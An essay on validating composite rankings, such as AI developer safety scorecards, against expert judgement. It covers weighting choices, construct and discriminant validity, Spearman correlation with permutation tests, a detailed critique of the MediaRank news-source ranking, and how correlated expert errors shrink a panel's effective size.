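# Checking AI safety scorecards against expert rankings: what the validation of composite indices teaches

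## Composite rankings and the ways of validating them

A composite index is a single score that combines several measurements, usually as a weighted sum. Governments, newspapers and research groups build these indices to compare things that no single measurement describes well, such as the development of countries or the quality of universities. Sorting the scores produces a ranking. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's research centre, cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 such indices. They are appealing because most people find one score easier to read than thirty separate indicators. But the handbook warns that a single score can hide a serious failing in one area, and that people can misuse an index to support a policy they already favour.

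AI safety scorecards apply this practice to AI developers. They are published grades or rankings of developers' safety practices, such as how they test models for dangerous capabilities before release or whether they protect employees who report problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages grades from a panel of outside experts. The non-profit SaferAI ranks companies' published safety frameworks, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran the AI Lab Watch project, and a Stanford centre has scored developers on the narrower matter of transparency.

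None of these grades can be checked against a known correct answer. Makers of rankings in other fields face the same problem, and they often respond by showing that their rankings agree with those of experts. *MediaRank* (Ye and Skiena, 2019), which ranks about 50,000 news sources, did this using 35 published rankings. Psychologists have long asked how much such agreement proves, because they have to defend tests of things they cannot see.

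### Parts and weights

An index is interpretable when a reader can inspect its parts and their weights and redo the sum. Suppose a scorecard rates three developers from 0 to 1 on testing, incident reporting and governance, and gives these parts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Developer A, rated 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61.

| Developer | Testing | Incident reporting | Governance | Weighted sum | Equal weights | Geometric mean |
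|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.61** | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 | **0.63** | 0.52 |

The last three columns use the same data, but each puts a different developer first. Equal weights favour C, which is weak only on testing. The geometric mean (here the cube root of the product of the three parts) favours B because it penalises uneven scores. An ordinary average does not, so in an example from *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a country with 0.5 on both of two indicators ties with a country that has 1.0 on one and zero on the other. The paper also compares 17 methods of combination on ten fictitious countries. Most gave similar rankings, and the differences mainly affected countries with unbalanced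 profiles. The invented developers above are unbalanced on purpose, so a real index's rankings will usually change less when its makers change the formula.

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. If one domain holds ten indicators and another holds four, weighting every indicator equally gives the larger domain two and a half times the influence. Makers of rankings seldom defend the exact weights they choose. Barari, Newsom and colleagues (2024) reviewed five well-known university rankings in *College Ranking Systems* and found little rationale for the precise percentages. Publishing the weights lets an outsider see how a different choice would change the order, but it doesn't show that any of the orders is right.

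### Constructs and criteria

The vocabulary for that further question comes largely from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is a quality that a score is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. For a scorecard, the construct is something like developer safety. A criterion is the outside standard against which an investigator validates the score. If the investigator collects the criterion some time after the score, the study tests predictive validity. An employer does this when checking whether a hiring test predicted later job performance, and comparing a scorecard with the accidents of the next five years would do the same. If the score and criterion date from about the same time, as when an investigator compares a scorecard with this year's expert opinion, the study tests concurrent validity.

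Both kinds of study assume that the criterion is valid, and Cronbach and Meehl thought this assumption was often unjustified. They imagine a researcher who wants to know whether the way patients count dots on a drawing test reveals "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist explains that he rated one easy-going patient as rigid because the man leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the two measures correlate, that is evidence only that they share something, and calling one of them "the criterion" doesn't make it more authoritative.

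People can also come to trust a measure more than the criterion they first used to validate it. They first judged heat by touch, and the mercury thermometer would have interested nobody if it had disagreed with touch altogether. But it replaced touch as the standard as different observers read the same value off the column, the melting point of a given material hardly varied from sample to sample, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments, and later came to trust the score over the teacher. Agreement with experts was a reasonable place to start in both cases, but the later confidence, especially in the thermometer, rested on evidence independent of the original judges.

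When no criterion is good enough, Cronbach and Meehl recommend testing a whole pattern of predictions, which they call construct validation. In their invented example, a proposed measure of proneness to anxiety correlates 0.50 with sweating of the palms when students hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against the rival reading that the test measures academic ambition, though no single correlation would settle the matter.

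Evidence of validity does not reduce to one "validity coefficient", though the data sometimes set limits on how much of a test's variation is relevant to what it is meant to measure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range.

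### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave the pattern of predictions a definite layout. They distinguished two kinds of agreement. Reliability is agreement between repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing, made by "maximally similar" methods. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same construct that use different methods, ideally as different as possible. The distinction is a matter of degree, since methods can be more or less alike. A panel that grades the same evidence twice gives information about reliability rather than convergent validity, however eminent its members are.

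They also required discriminant validity, meaning that a score should not agree strongly with measures of things it is not meant to capture. Their classic example of failure is a social intelligence test that Robert Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so the test was not measuring a separate social ability. A safety scorecard would have a comparable problem if it correlated with company size or fame as strongly as with any measure of safety.

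To check both properties at once, an investigator measures at least two constructs (traits, in psychology) by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske give an example of the smallest possible matrix, two traits by two methods, using data on 166 people that G. D. Mayo published in 1956. The traits are intelligence and effort, and the methods are peer ratings and objective measures. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

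| | Peers: intelligence | Peers: effort | Objective: intelligence | Objective: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers: intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
| Peers: effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Objective: intelligence | **0.46** | 0.29 | | |
| Objective: effort | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | |

The bold figures are the convergent validities, where the trait is the same and the method differs. Someone who saw only these, 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, would probably call the peer ratings fairly good. Campbell and Fiske ask for more. A convergent validity should exceed the correlations in its row and column where both trait and method differ, and here peer-rated intelligence correlates with objectively measured effort at 0.46, exactly as well as with objectively measured intelligence. It should preferably also exceed the correlation between different traits under one method. Peers' ratings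 of intelligence and effort correlate at 0.66, while the objective measures of the same two traits correlate at only 0.10. Most of that gap looks like a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person colours every rating. (Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement, a similar pattern of correlations among the traits under every method, needs three traits or more.)

This procedure depends on the methods being different. Campbell and Fiske write that, wherever possible, the methods should be completely independent, with no prior reason to think that they share sources of error. Where that isn't possible, they recommend different data sources, different scoring procedures, and observers in different roles. One of their own datasets illustrates the risk of using methods that aren't independent. In a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, the trainees rated themselves on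 22 traits, three teammates rated each of them, and the assessment staff rated them after seeing the other ratings. Staff and teammates agreed best, with a correlation of 0.71 for assertiveness, against 0.46 between teammates and the trainees themselves. Campbell and Fiske attribute this only partly to the shared information, because staff and teammates were also both judging from outside and both sets of ratings pooled three judges. But the 0.71 doesn't show how closely the staff would have agreed with the teammates without seeing the other ratings.

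Rankings lose independence in much the same way. Barari, Park and Paddock (2025), in *International College Ranking Systems*, point out that academics who answer reputation surveys may be repeating what they learned from earlier rankings, in which case the rankings partly create the reputation they measure. Overlap can also come from an index's own components. Many indices of sustainable development include national income, and the OECD handbook advises removing it before correlating the index with national income.

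### Spearman's rank correlation

To say how closely two rankings agree, researchers commonly use Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose an index and an expert panel rank five developers as follows.

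| Developer | Index rank | Expert rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Squaring gives large disagreements more weight, so developer B, which is two places out, contributes as much as four developers that are each one place out. When items tie, researchers give each the average of the ranks they occupy and compute an ordinary correlation on those ranks.

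Ranking discards the distances between scores. In the earlier example, A led B by 0.01 and B led C by 0.08, but each gap becomes a difference of one place. If two rankings order nearly tied items differently, ρ therefore drops as much as it would if the items' scores were far apart.

### The exact permutation test

With few items, a high ρ can easily arise by chance, and the exact permutation test measures how easily. The test assumes that the experts' order is unrelated to the index's order, so that every possible order is equally likely. The researcher computes ρ between the index and each possible order. The p-value is the share of orders that match the index at least as strongly as the experts' order does. A two-sided test counts strong disagreement as well as strong agreement.

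With only four items, no match between a scorecard and an expert ranking can reach the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. Four items have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. One gives ρ = 1 and one, the reverse, gives ρ = −1, so even a perfect match has a p of 2/24, or 0.083. If the experts swap one pair of neighbours, ρ is still 0.80, but eight of the 24 orders are at least that extreme, and p rises to 0.33.

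A fifth item raises the number of possible orders to 120, so a perfect match has a p of 2/120, or 0.017. The ρ of 0.70 in the worked example has a p of 0.23, because 28 of the 120 orders are at least as extreme.

A small p-value is evidence against only one explanation, that the two rankings are unrelated. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that rejecting this kind of hypothesis does not complete construct validation. If the experts and the makers of an index had both relied on the same company reports, their rankings could match perfectly, and the p-value would be the same as if they had reached those rankings by investigating the companies independently.

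## The MediaRank study and its thirty-five published rankings

Ye and Skiena, two computer scientists at Stony Brook University, designed MediaRank to score news sources without human raters. They thought checking articles one at a time was too slow for daily news, and that journalists could rate outlets accurately but never cover enough of them. Their system ran on about a hundred servers, which collected a million web pages and two million tweets a day. It tracked 50,696 sources in 68 countries, and only 36 per cent of the sources published in English.

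Nobody had correct scores for these sources, so Ye and Skiena picked signals that journalists associate with good reporting, combined them into one score, and compared the resulting order with 35 rankings that other people had published. They call these "expert rankings", although many came from websites that measured audiences or gave no method.

### The six signals

MediaRank's main signal is an outlet's reputation among other news outlets. Ye and Skiena extracted the links from 23 million articles collected from September 2017 to February 2018 and treated them as citations. They discarded the two-thirds of the 65 million citations that pointed back to the outlet's own pages. On the remaining 22 million they ran PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Each source passes its score on to the sources it cites, and the computation repeats until the scores settle,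 so a citation from a much-cited newspaper counts for more than one from an obscure blog. Counting only the links inside articles improved the ranking. When Ye and Skiena counted every link on a page, including advertisements and sponsored items, the link-sharing site Digg ranked sixth, compared with 71st on citations alone.

Popularity comes from Alexa, a web-traffic service that has since closed. Breadth is the number of different well-known people an outlet names. Political bias is the difference in tone between an outlet's sentences about left-wing politicians and its sentences about right-wing ones. All three scores, like reputation, run from 0 to 1.

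The last two signals are yes-or-no penalties for behaviour that the authors attribute to financial pressure. For one, they trained a classifier to estimate whether a Twitter account is a bot (an account run by a program) and averaged the estimates over the accounts that tweeted links to each outlet. For the other, they counted advertisements on each outlet's pages. An outlet incurs a penalty for each measure on which it exceeds the 95th percentile.

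Some of these are rather indirect measures of quality. An outlet that publishes more will name more people even if its coverage is no better, and MediaRank's top 500 sources averaged 47 articles a day, compared with 2.3 for those ranked below 20,000. The bot penalty is based on the assumption that if many bots tweet an outlet's links, the outlet probably hired them, but anyone can set one up.

For political bias, the MediaRank study did have outside labels to test against. Its method agreed with the website AllSides on whether an outlet leaned left or right for 76 per cent of 71 outlets, and with the website Media Bias/Fact Check for 68 per cent of 653 outlets. Guessing would get about half right. The 71 were easier cases because the study had excluded outlets that AllSides labelled as centrist and those on which AllSides' editors and readers disagreed.

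### The scoring formula

MediaRank multiplies a weighted sum of the first four signals by 0.95 for each penalty:

R = (1.65 × reputation − 0.35 × popularity + 0.05 × breadth − 0.10 × bias) × 0.95^k,

where k is the number of penalties, from 0 to 2. The minus sign on popularity looks like a mistake, but Alexa gave the busiest site rank 1, so a high value means little traffic. Ye and Skiena explain only that the weights reflect the direction in which each signal runs.

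An invented newspaper with a reputation of 0.60, a popularity value of 0.05 (a busy site), a breadth of 0.40 and a bias of 0.10 has a weighted sum of 0.990 − 0.0175 + 0.020 − 0.010, or 0.98. One penalty lowers the score to 0.93, and a second lowers it to 0.89. These deductions are mild. The authors found as many as twenty advertisements on a single page of the *Daily Mail*, yet it still ranked tenth among the world's general news sources after its penalty.

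If we ignore the signs, reputation has 77 per cent of the total weight, popularity 16 per cent, bias 5 per cent and breadth 2 per cent. MediaRank is therefore mostly a ranking by citations and, to a lesser extent, by traffic. The MediaRank paper describes it as surprising that politically neutral outlets did not rank highest, and that the highest-ranked sources in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia favoured left-wing parties. The formula does little to prevent this, because the most biased outlet possible loses 0.10 points, which an extra 0.06 of reputation offsets.

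Ye and Skiena write that they set the weights and the penalty "empirically", without explaining further. The word usually means that researchers tried several values and kept the ones that worked. If Ye and Skiena judged what worked by agreement with the 35 published lists, the tuning accounts for some of the agreement they later found. Tuning only four weights limits this effect, and they may not have used the lists that way. They could have ruled it out by tuning on some of the lists and testing on the rest. They also don't report how much the ranking would change under different weights.

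### The reported agreement

For each published list, Ye and Skiena took the outlets that MediaRank also tracks and computed Spearman's ρ between the two rankings. The correlation was positive for 34 of the 35 lists, with a mean of 0.57. (Their introduction gives 0.58, the mean of a different column in the same table.) For 24 lists the p-value was below 0.05, and the mean correlation among those 24 was 0.69. Chance doesn't explain this pattern, because only about two of the 35 lists would be expected to reach that threshold if MediaRank were unrelated to all of them.

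The comparison covers general news, sport, entertainment, business and technology, and includes lists of French, German, Italian, Spanish and Russian outlets. The MediaRank paper reports every result, including the negative one, with the length of each list and the number of outlets that matched. Readers can therefore redo the calculations, and some of the headline figures look different when they do.

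The mean correlation of 0.69 is the least informative of these figures because it covers only the lists with statistically significant correlations. A short list can reach significance only if its correlation is high, so restricting the mean to significant lists mostly selects high values. The 11 lists that did not reach significance average 0.32.

The number of matching outlets runs from 3 to 97, and the shortest lists produce the most extreme correlations. A German list from a publisher called DeutschLand matched MediaRank perfectly, with a ρ of 1.00 and a printed p-value of zero. That result rests on four outlets, too few for even a perfect match to be significant in an exact permutation test. The zero appears to come from a common approximation,

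t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)),

which works tolerably for long lists. It also reproduces the p-values that the authors print for their other very short lists. When ρ is exactly 1 the denominator is zero, t is infinite, and the software reports a p of zero. The count of significant lists should therefore be 23.

The single negative correlation, −0.50, means even less. It comes from a list by FluentU, a language-learning company, with only three outlets that matched MediaRank's. Three items have six possible orders, and all six give a ρ of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the exact p-value is 1, the highest possible. Leaving this list out would not make "34 of 35" more or less impressive. A safety scorecard that covers a handful of AI developers would allow only comparisons about this short.

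### Fifteen publishers

The 35 lists came from 15 publishers. Two of these, the websites FeedSpot and AllYouCanRead, supplied 22 of the lists, each contributing one for every country, language or topic that Ye and Skiena examined. The other 13 publishers supplied one list each.

| Publisher | Lists | Matching entries | Mean ρ | Lists with p < 0.05, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeedSpot | 11 | 356 | 0.71 | 7 |
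| AllYouCanRead | 11 | 271 | 0.54 | 10 |
| Thirteen others | 13 | 287 | 0.48 | 7 |
| All | 35 | 914 | 0.57 | 24 |

If each publisher counts once, with its lists averaged, the overall mean falls from 0.57 to 0.50, partly because of the tiny FluentU list. Without FluentU and DeutschLand, it is 0.54. Agreement is still moderate, but the regrouping mainly reduces the amount of evidence for it. Lists from one publisher share its criteria and blind spots, so eleven of them carry less information than lists from eleven unconnected publishers would.

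Excluding the lists from FeedSpot and AllYouCanRead would weaken the evidence most for languages other than English, because the two websites made ten of the thirteen lists that rank outlets in those languages. The other three are the DeutschLand list, the FluentU list and BlogHub's list of 20 French outlets. The BlogHub list's correlation with MediaRank was only 0.29 and was not statistically significant. These three lists alone would provide almost no evidence that MediaRank works outside English.

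FeedSpot also accounts for the most striking single results. Its four lists with the most matching outlets cover American, technology, Canadian and business news, and their correlations run from 0.79 to 0.95. The American list had the 0.95 correlation, with 97 matching outlets. The list from NuzzelRank, a rival ranking system, also had 97 matching outlets, but its correlation was 0.55. Under the formula for ρ, these correlations mean that an outlet's position on MediaRank typically differed from its position on FeedSpot's American list by about 9 places (as a root mean square), and from its position on NuzzelRank's list by about 27. Two unrelated orders would differ by about 40 places.

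Part of that gap may come from which sources each ranking covered. FeedSpot's American list ran from the *New York Times* down to local sites, and two rankings agree more easily when the items differ greatly in size. NuzzelRank released only its top 99 sources. But a correlation of 0.95 is very high for two independent judgements of something as debatable as news quality. It is closer to what Campbell and Fiske would expect from measuring the same thing twice by similar methods.

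### How the list makers ordered their outlets

FeedSpot is a feed reader, an app for following many websites in one place. In April 2017 it judged American news sites by their reputation and ranking on Google, their influence and popularity on social media, the quality and consistency of their posts, and a review by FeedSpot's editors, according to *Feedspot Ranks Times of San Diego Among 100 Top News Websites* (Jennewein, 2017). The first two criteria measure reach. FeedSpot listed the same four for political blogs and added that it picked the blogs "using search and social metrics", according to the Washington Examiner's *Feedspot names Red Alert Politics #16 on Top Political Blogs list*. For a later American list, which appears in Vivid Maps' *Most Searched and Visited News Sites by U.S. State*, FeedSpot dropped editorial review and used traffic, followers, freshness and "domain authority",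 an estimate of how well a site will do in search results.

Some of FeedSpot's figures were also wrong. A blog at Patheos, a large religion website, ranked tenth on a FeedSpot list of Buddhist blogs, and its blogger warned readers about the numbers. FeedSpot had credited the blog with 77,475 Facebook fans that it didn't have. The Alexa rank listed for it was probably for the whole of Patheos, which hosts scores of other blogs.

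AllYouCanRead is a directory of newspapers and magazines. Its current American list, *Top US Newspapers & News Media*, opens with the *New York Times*, CNN and Reuters and describes each outlet in a sentence or two, but doesn't explain the order. The site earns a commission when readers buy through its links, as it discloses in *Top 10 News Magazines*. That could be a reason to put popular magazines near the top, though nothing shows that it affected the lists in the study. Ye and Skiena used 22 lists from FeedSpot and AllYouCanRead to validate MediaRank, although they had marked both sites as not "interpretable" when comparing MediaRank with other systems.

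In at least one case, the list maker and MediaRank drew on the same data, Alexa's traffic rank. The business website eBizMBA ranks sites by averaging their positions in several traffic rankings. Pearltrees' *Top 15 Most Popular Reference Websites* reproduces this method from eBizMBA's lists of search engines and social networks, and Wonder's *What are the top US blogs on the web?* describes it for a December 2016 list of blogs. The average includes Alexa's rank in each case. The MediaRank study used eBizMBA's list of business sites, which was very probably compiled in the same way, and found a correlation of 0.75.

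Ye and Skiena sorted Alexa's million ranks into 20 tiers of 50,000 each. If MediaRank's formula uses those tiers, as their description suggests, nearly every well-known outlet falls into the top tier and gets the same popularity value. Popularity then hardly affects the order among them, which counts against the idea that MediaRank agrees with Alexa-based rankings simply because it uses Alexa data.

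The overlap is more likely to come through reputation. Outlets with large audiences tend to publish more, and other journalists read and cite them more. Ye and Skiena found that reputation, popularity and breadth were all highly correlated in a sample of 600 sources, though they drew equal numbers from six tiers of MediaRank's own ranking, which probably strengthened those correlations. They present the link between popularity and reputation as support for their approach, since good outlets ought to attract readers. It could equally mean that the citation signal largely measures size. Campbell and Fiske's demand for discriminant validity applies here. Ye and Skiena could have partly met it by correlating each of the 35 lists with Alexa's full ranking alone, but they report no such comparison. If traffic had matched the lists as well as MediaRank did, the agreement would have given no reason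 to think that MediaRank measures anything beyond prominence.

Other list makers also relied on audiences or votes. Agility PR Solutions' *Top 10 U.S. Newspapers by Web Visitors* orders American papers by audience, and the company's Canadian list, which is the one in the study, may well do the same. Ranker's lists depend on its readers' votes and opinions, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Ranker*. The Canadian list and Ranker's list had correlations of 0.41 and 0.40 with MediaRank, so lists based on audience size or popular votes do not always match MediaRank closely.

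The Forbes list comes closest to what most people would call expert judgement. It is probably *10 Orgs That Reject "Alternative" Facts*, which first appeared on the Forbes website in 2017 and is now available at Religion Unplugged. The article's ten entries name twelve outlets, the same number as in the study. A journalist wrote it to recommend outlets where readers could "most often find real, reported facts". It discusses quality in the ordinary sense, including whether outlets correct their errors, follow a code of ethics and dismiss reporters who fabricate stories. The journalist also disclosed having worked, interned or freelanced for five of the twelve outlets, including the top three. That experience provided knowledge of the outlets but may also have led to favouritism. The list's correlation with MediaRank was 0.56 (p = 0.056), which narrowly missed significance.

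FluentU's list seems to come from its page *11 Russian News Resources* (2016), which suggests news sites to people learning Russian and doesn't rank them by quality. (The study counted seven sources, and FluentU has since revised the page.) TASS, the state news agency, comes first. FluentU notes that critics have accused *Pravda* and Russia Today of spreading propaganda, but recommends both for language practice. A low correlation with such a list therefore doesn't count against MediaRank, just as a high one wouldn't have counted in its favour.

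### The disagreements with NuzzelRank

Ye and Skiena considered NuzzelRank the system most comparable to their own. Nuzzel was an app that searched a user's Twitter or Facebook feed for the links that friends shared most, according to Nieman Lab's *Nuzzel with a new batch of news savvy investors wants to bring* (2015). NuzzelRank ranked news sources using users' reading behaviour, measures of engagement and authority, and signals from reliability projects such as NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites. Counting NuzzelRank, FeedSpot and eBizMBA, at least 13 of the lists used some measure of audience or online reach. NuzzelRank's correlation with MediaRank is 0.55 in the paper's results table but 0.52 in its introduction. Nieman Lab reported in May 2021 that Nuzzel was closing after Twitter bought its owner, so nobody can repeat the comparison with fresh data.

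Ye and Skiena listed the outlets on which the two systems differed most. Among the 97 shared outlets, MediaRank put the entertainment magazine *Variety* 16th and the journal *Nature* 14th, while NuzzelRank put them 92nd and 76th. NuzzelRank placed the technology site VentureBeat 59th, but it came 6,521st on MediaRank's full list. Ye and Skiena thought these differences supported their system, writing that MediaRank ranked "sources of record" higher and NuzzelRank ranked "blog-oriented sources" higher. That description fits VentureBeat better than some of the others, since the ten outlets that NuzzelRank ranked highest relative to MediaRank include the *Boston Globe* and the investigative newsroom ProPublica, which was 38th on NuzzelRank and 381st on MediaRank.

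MediaRank may have been right about most of these outlets. But the authors counted agreement with NuzzelRank as evidence for their index and explained disagreement as a weakness of NuzzelRank, so the comparison could not count against the index. To avoid this, they would have needed to say beforehand which disagreements would count as errors by MediaRank, or to use a third source of evidence on the disputed outlets.

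### The "quality" column

Ye and Skiena print a second figure, headed "quality", beside each correlation. They wanted to show that MediaRank agrees with the list makers about which outlets belong on a list, as well as about their order. They add up the reciprocals of the outlets' MediaRank positions, so that first place contributes 1, second place 1/2 and tenth place 1/10. They then rescale the sum so that the best possible set of outlets scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The average over the 35 lists is 0.58.

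This measure is circular as a grade for the lists, because MediaRank supplies all the ranks and the list maker's own order isn't used. If MediaRank had put the world's worst tabloids at the top, a list of those tabloids would have a quality close to 1. The figure does carry some information, because the list makers presumably chose their outlets without consulting MediaRank, and a high value means that MediaRank also places some of those outlets near the top. The MediaRank paper interprets this as "we agree with the experts that these sources are important". But importance is a weaker property than quality, and the dispute is over whether MediaRank measures more than importance.

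The reciprocals also let one or two top outlets dominate the result. A list of five outlets has a quality of 0.28 if they hold places 6 to 10 on MediaRank, but 0.44 if one holds first place and the other four are around 10,000th. This may be why the quality column sometimes seems at odds with the correlations. The three matching outlets on FluentU's list have a quality of 0.70, higher than the 0.66 for FeedSpot's 97 American outlets. FeedSpot's Russian list has a quality of only 0.18, though its correlation, 0.94, is one of the best in the study.

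### Prominent outlets and the other tens of thousands

Ye and Skiena state that the 35 lists mention 1,051 distinct sources, of which MediaRank tracks 914, or 87 per cent. But 1,051 is exactly the sum of the lengths of the 35 lists, and 914 is the sum of the matches. Ye and Skiena seem to have counted each outlet once for every list it appeared on, and the *New York Times* must have appeared on several. The real number of distinct outlets is lower, and even 914 would be only 1.8 per cent of the sources that MediaRank ranks.

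That small share isn't a random sample, because people who publish lists of the top news sites choose sites that their readers have heard of. This makes the test harder in one respect, since correlations usually shrink when all the items come from the same end of the scale. If the list makers had ranked a random sample of the 50,696 sources, they would surely have put the few famous ones first, as MediaRank does, and ρ might have been higher than 0.57. But that agreement too would come from the gap between famous and obscure sources. Lists of the top 10 or the top 100 provide no evidence about whether a source in 15,000th place deserves to be above one in 40,000th place.

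MediaRank's main signal is also weakest among the obscure sources. By the study's count, the top 500 received about a thousand times as many citations per article as the sources below 20,000th place. A few links more or less can move a rarely cited outlet a long way in the ranking. PageRank usually produces a few large scores and many tiny ones. If the study rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 without reducing that skew, most sources have a reputation close to zero, and much of their order depends on the traffic tier. In that part of the ranking, MediaRank would be closer to a popularity index than its weights suggest, and no published list covers enough of it to show whether that matters.

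Ye and Skiena hoped to build a service that would tell web users when they were reading a low-quality source, so the bottom of the ranking matters most. Validation against lists of recommended outlets barely tests that part. NewsGuard's ratings already existed and would have been a better criterion. Ye and Skiena praised the accuracy of NewsGuard's journalists and discussed it as a rival system, but it isn't among the 35 rankings, perhaps because it rates sites individually and doesn't put them in order. NewsGuard (2019) launched its News Website Reliability Index that November as a benchmark for telling generally reliable sites from generally unreliable ones. NewsGuard covered fewer countries and languages than MediaRank, so a comparison with its ratings would have tested only part of the ranking, but that part would have included some low-quality sites.

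## What statistics says about few experts, shared errors and few companies

A panel of experts may hold much less information than its size suggests, like the 35 lists from 15 publishers in the MediaRank study. Experts on AI safety read many of the same documents and talk to one another, which can lead them to make the same errors. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the less information the panel provides.

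### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts grade a company, and each grade is the company's true grade plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The panel's grade is the mean of the n grades, so its error is the mean of the n errors. The variance of that mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², which gives

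variance of the mean = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

A panel of m fully independent experts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.5, 35 experts are equivalent to 35/18, or about 1.9, independent experts, and seven are equivalent to 7/4, or 1.75. The extra 28 people add about a fifth of one independent expert. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

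| Correlation of errors (r) | 7 experts | 15 experts | 35 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 | 35 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This result is old in decision analysis. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little, which they called surprising.

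Real experts' errors won't all have the same correlation, but Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the variance formula still holds on average for groups drawn from a larger panel, if s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by s². They applied it to a quarterly survey of about 40 professional forecasters in the United States. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. At the low end of each range, 40 forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.7 on inflation. For growth in the next quarter, averaging five forecasters cut the mean squared error by 16 per cent compared with using one, and averaging fifteen cut it by only 18.5 per cent.

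Some of that correlation comes from unforeseeable events, which throw off every forecast at once. People who grade a company's existing practices don't have to predict anything, so their r may well be lower. This is hard to check, because r is a correlation between errors, and calculating an error requires the right answer. Economists' errors can be calculated once growth figures are published, but developer safety has no such figure, so anyone who wants r for a safety panel has to guess it from what the experts read and whom they listen to.

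In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than between models from different developers (0.39). Using one model from each developer lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93.

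Kohli also estimates that ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8. This offers limited reassurance about human panels because the calculation can't show how often people go wrong together. It draws each person's label independently from the pooled answers and treats the majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as a mistake.

Keeping experts apart while they grade removes only some of the correlation between their errors. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding autonomously from having different perspectives, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Experts who grade alone decide autonomously, but they can still make the same mistakes if they all learned about the companies from the same reports.

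The formula applies to averages, which panels usually use to combine grades. It is less reliable for majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which a majority verdict keeps getting more sensitive to the evidence as the group grows, even though the effective number has a ceiling.

### Errors that every expert shares

A bias that all the experts have in common doesn't average out at all. Suppose that companies' documents tend to leave out failures, and that every expert therefore grades b points too generously. Each expert also makes an individual error with variance s², unrelated to anyone else's. The panel's error is then b plus the mean of the individual errors. Squaring this gives b², the square of the mean individual error, and a cross term that averages zero. So

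expected squared error of the panel = b² + s²/n.

On a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a B is worth 3, take b = 0.5 and s = 0.8.

| Panel | b² | s²/n | Expected squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 experts with the bias | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.341 | 0.58 |
| 35 experts with the bias | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.268 | 0.52 |
| 3 experts without it | 0 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.46 |

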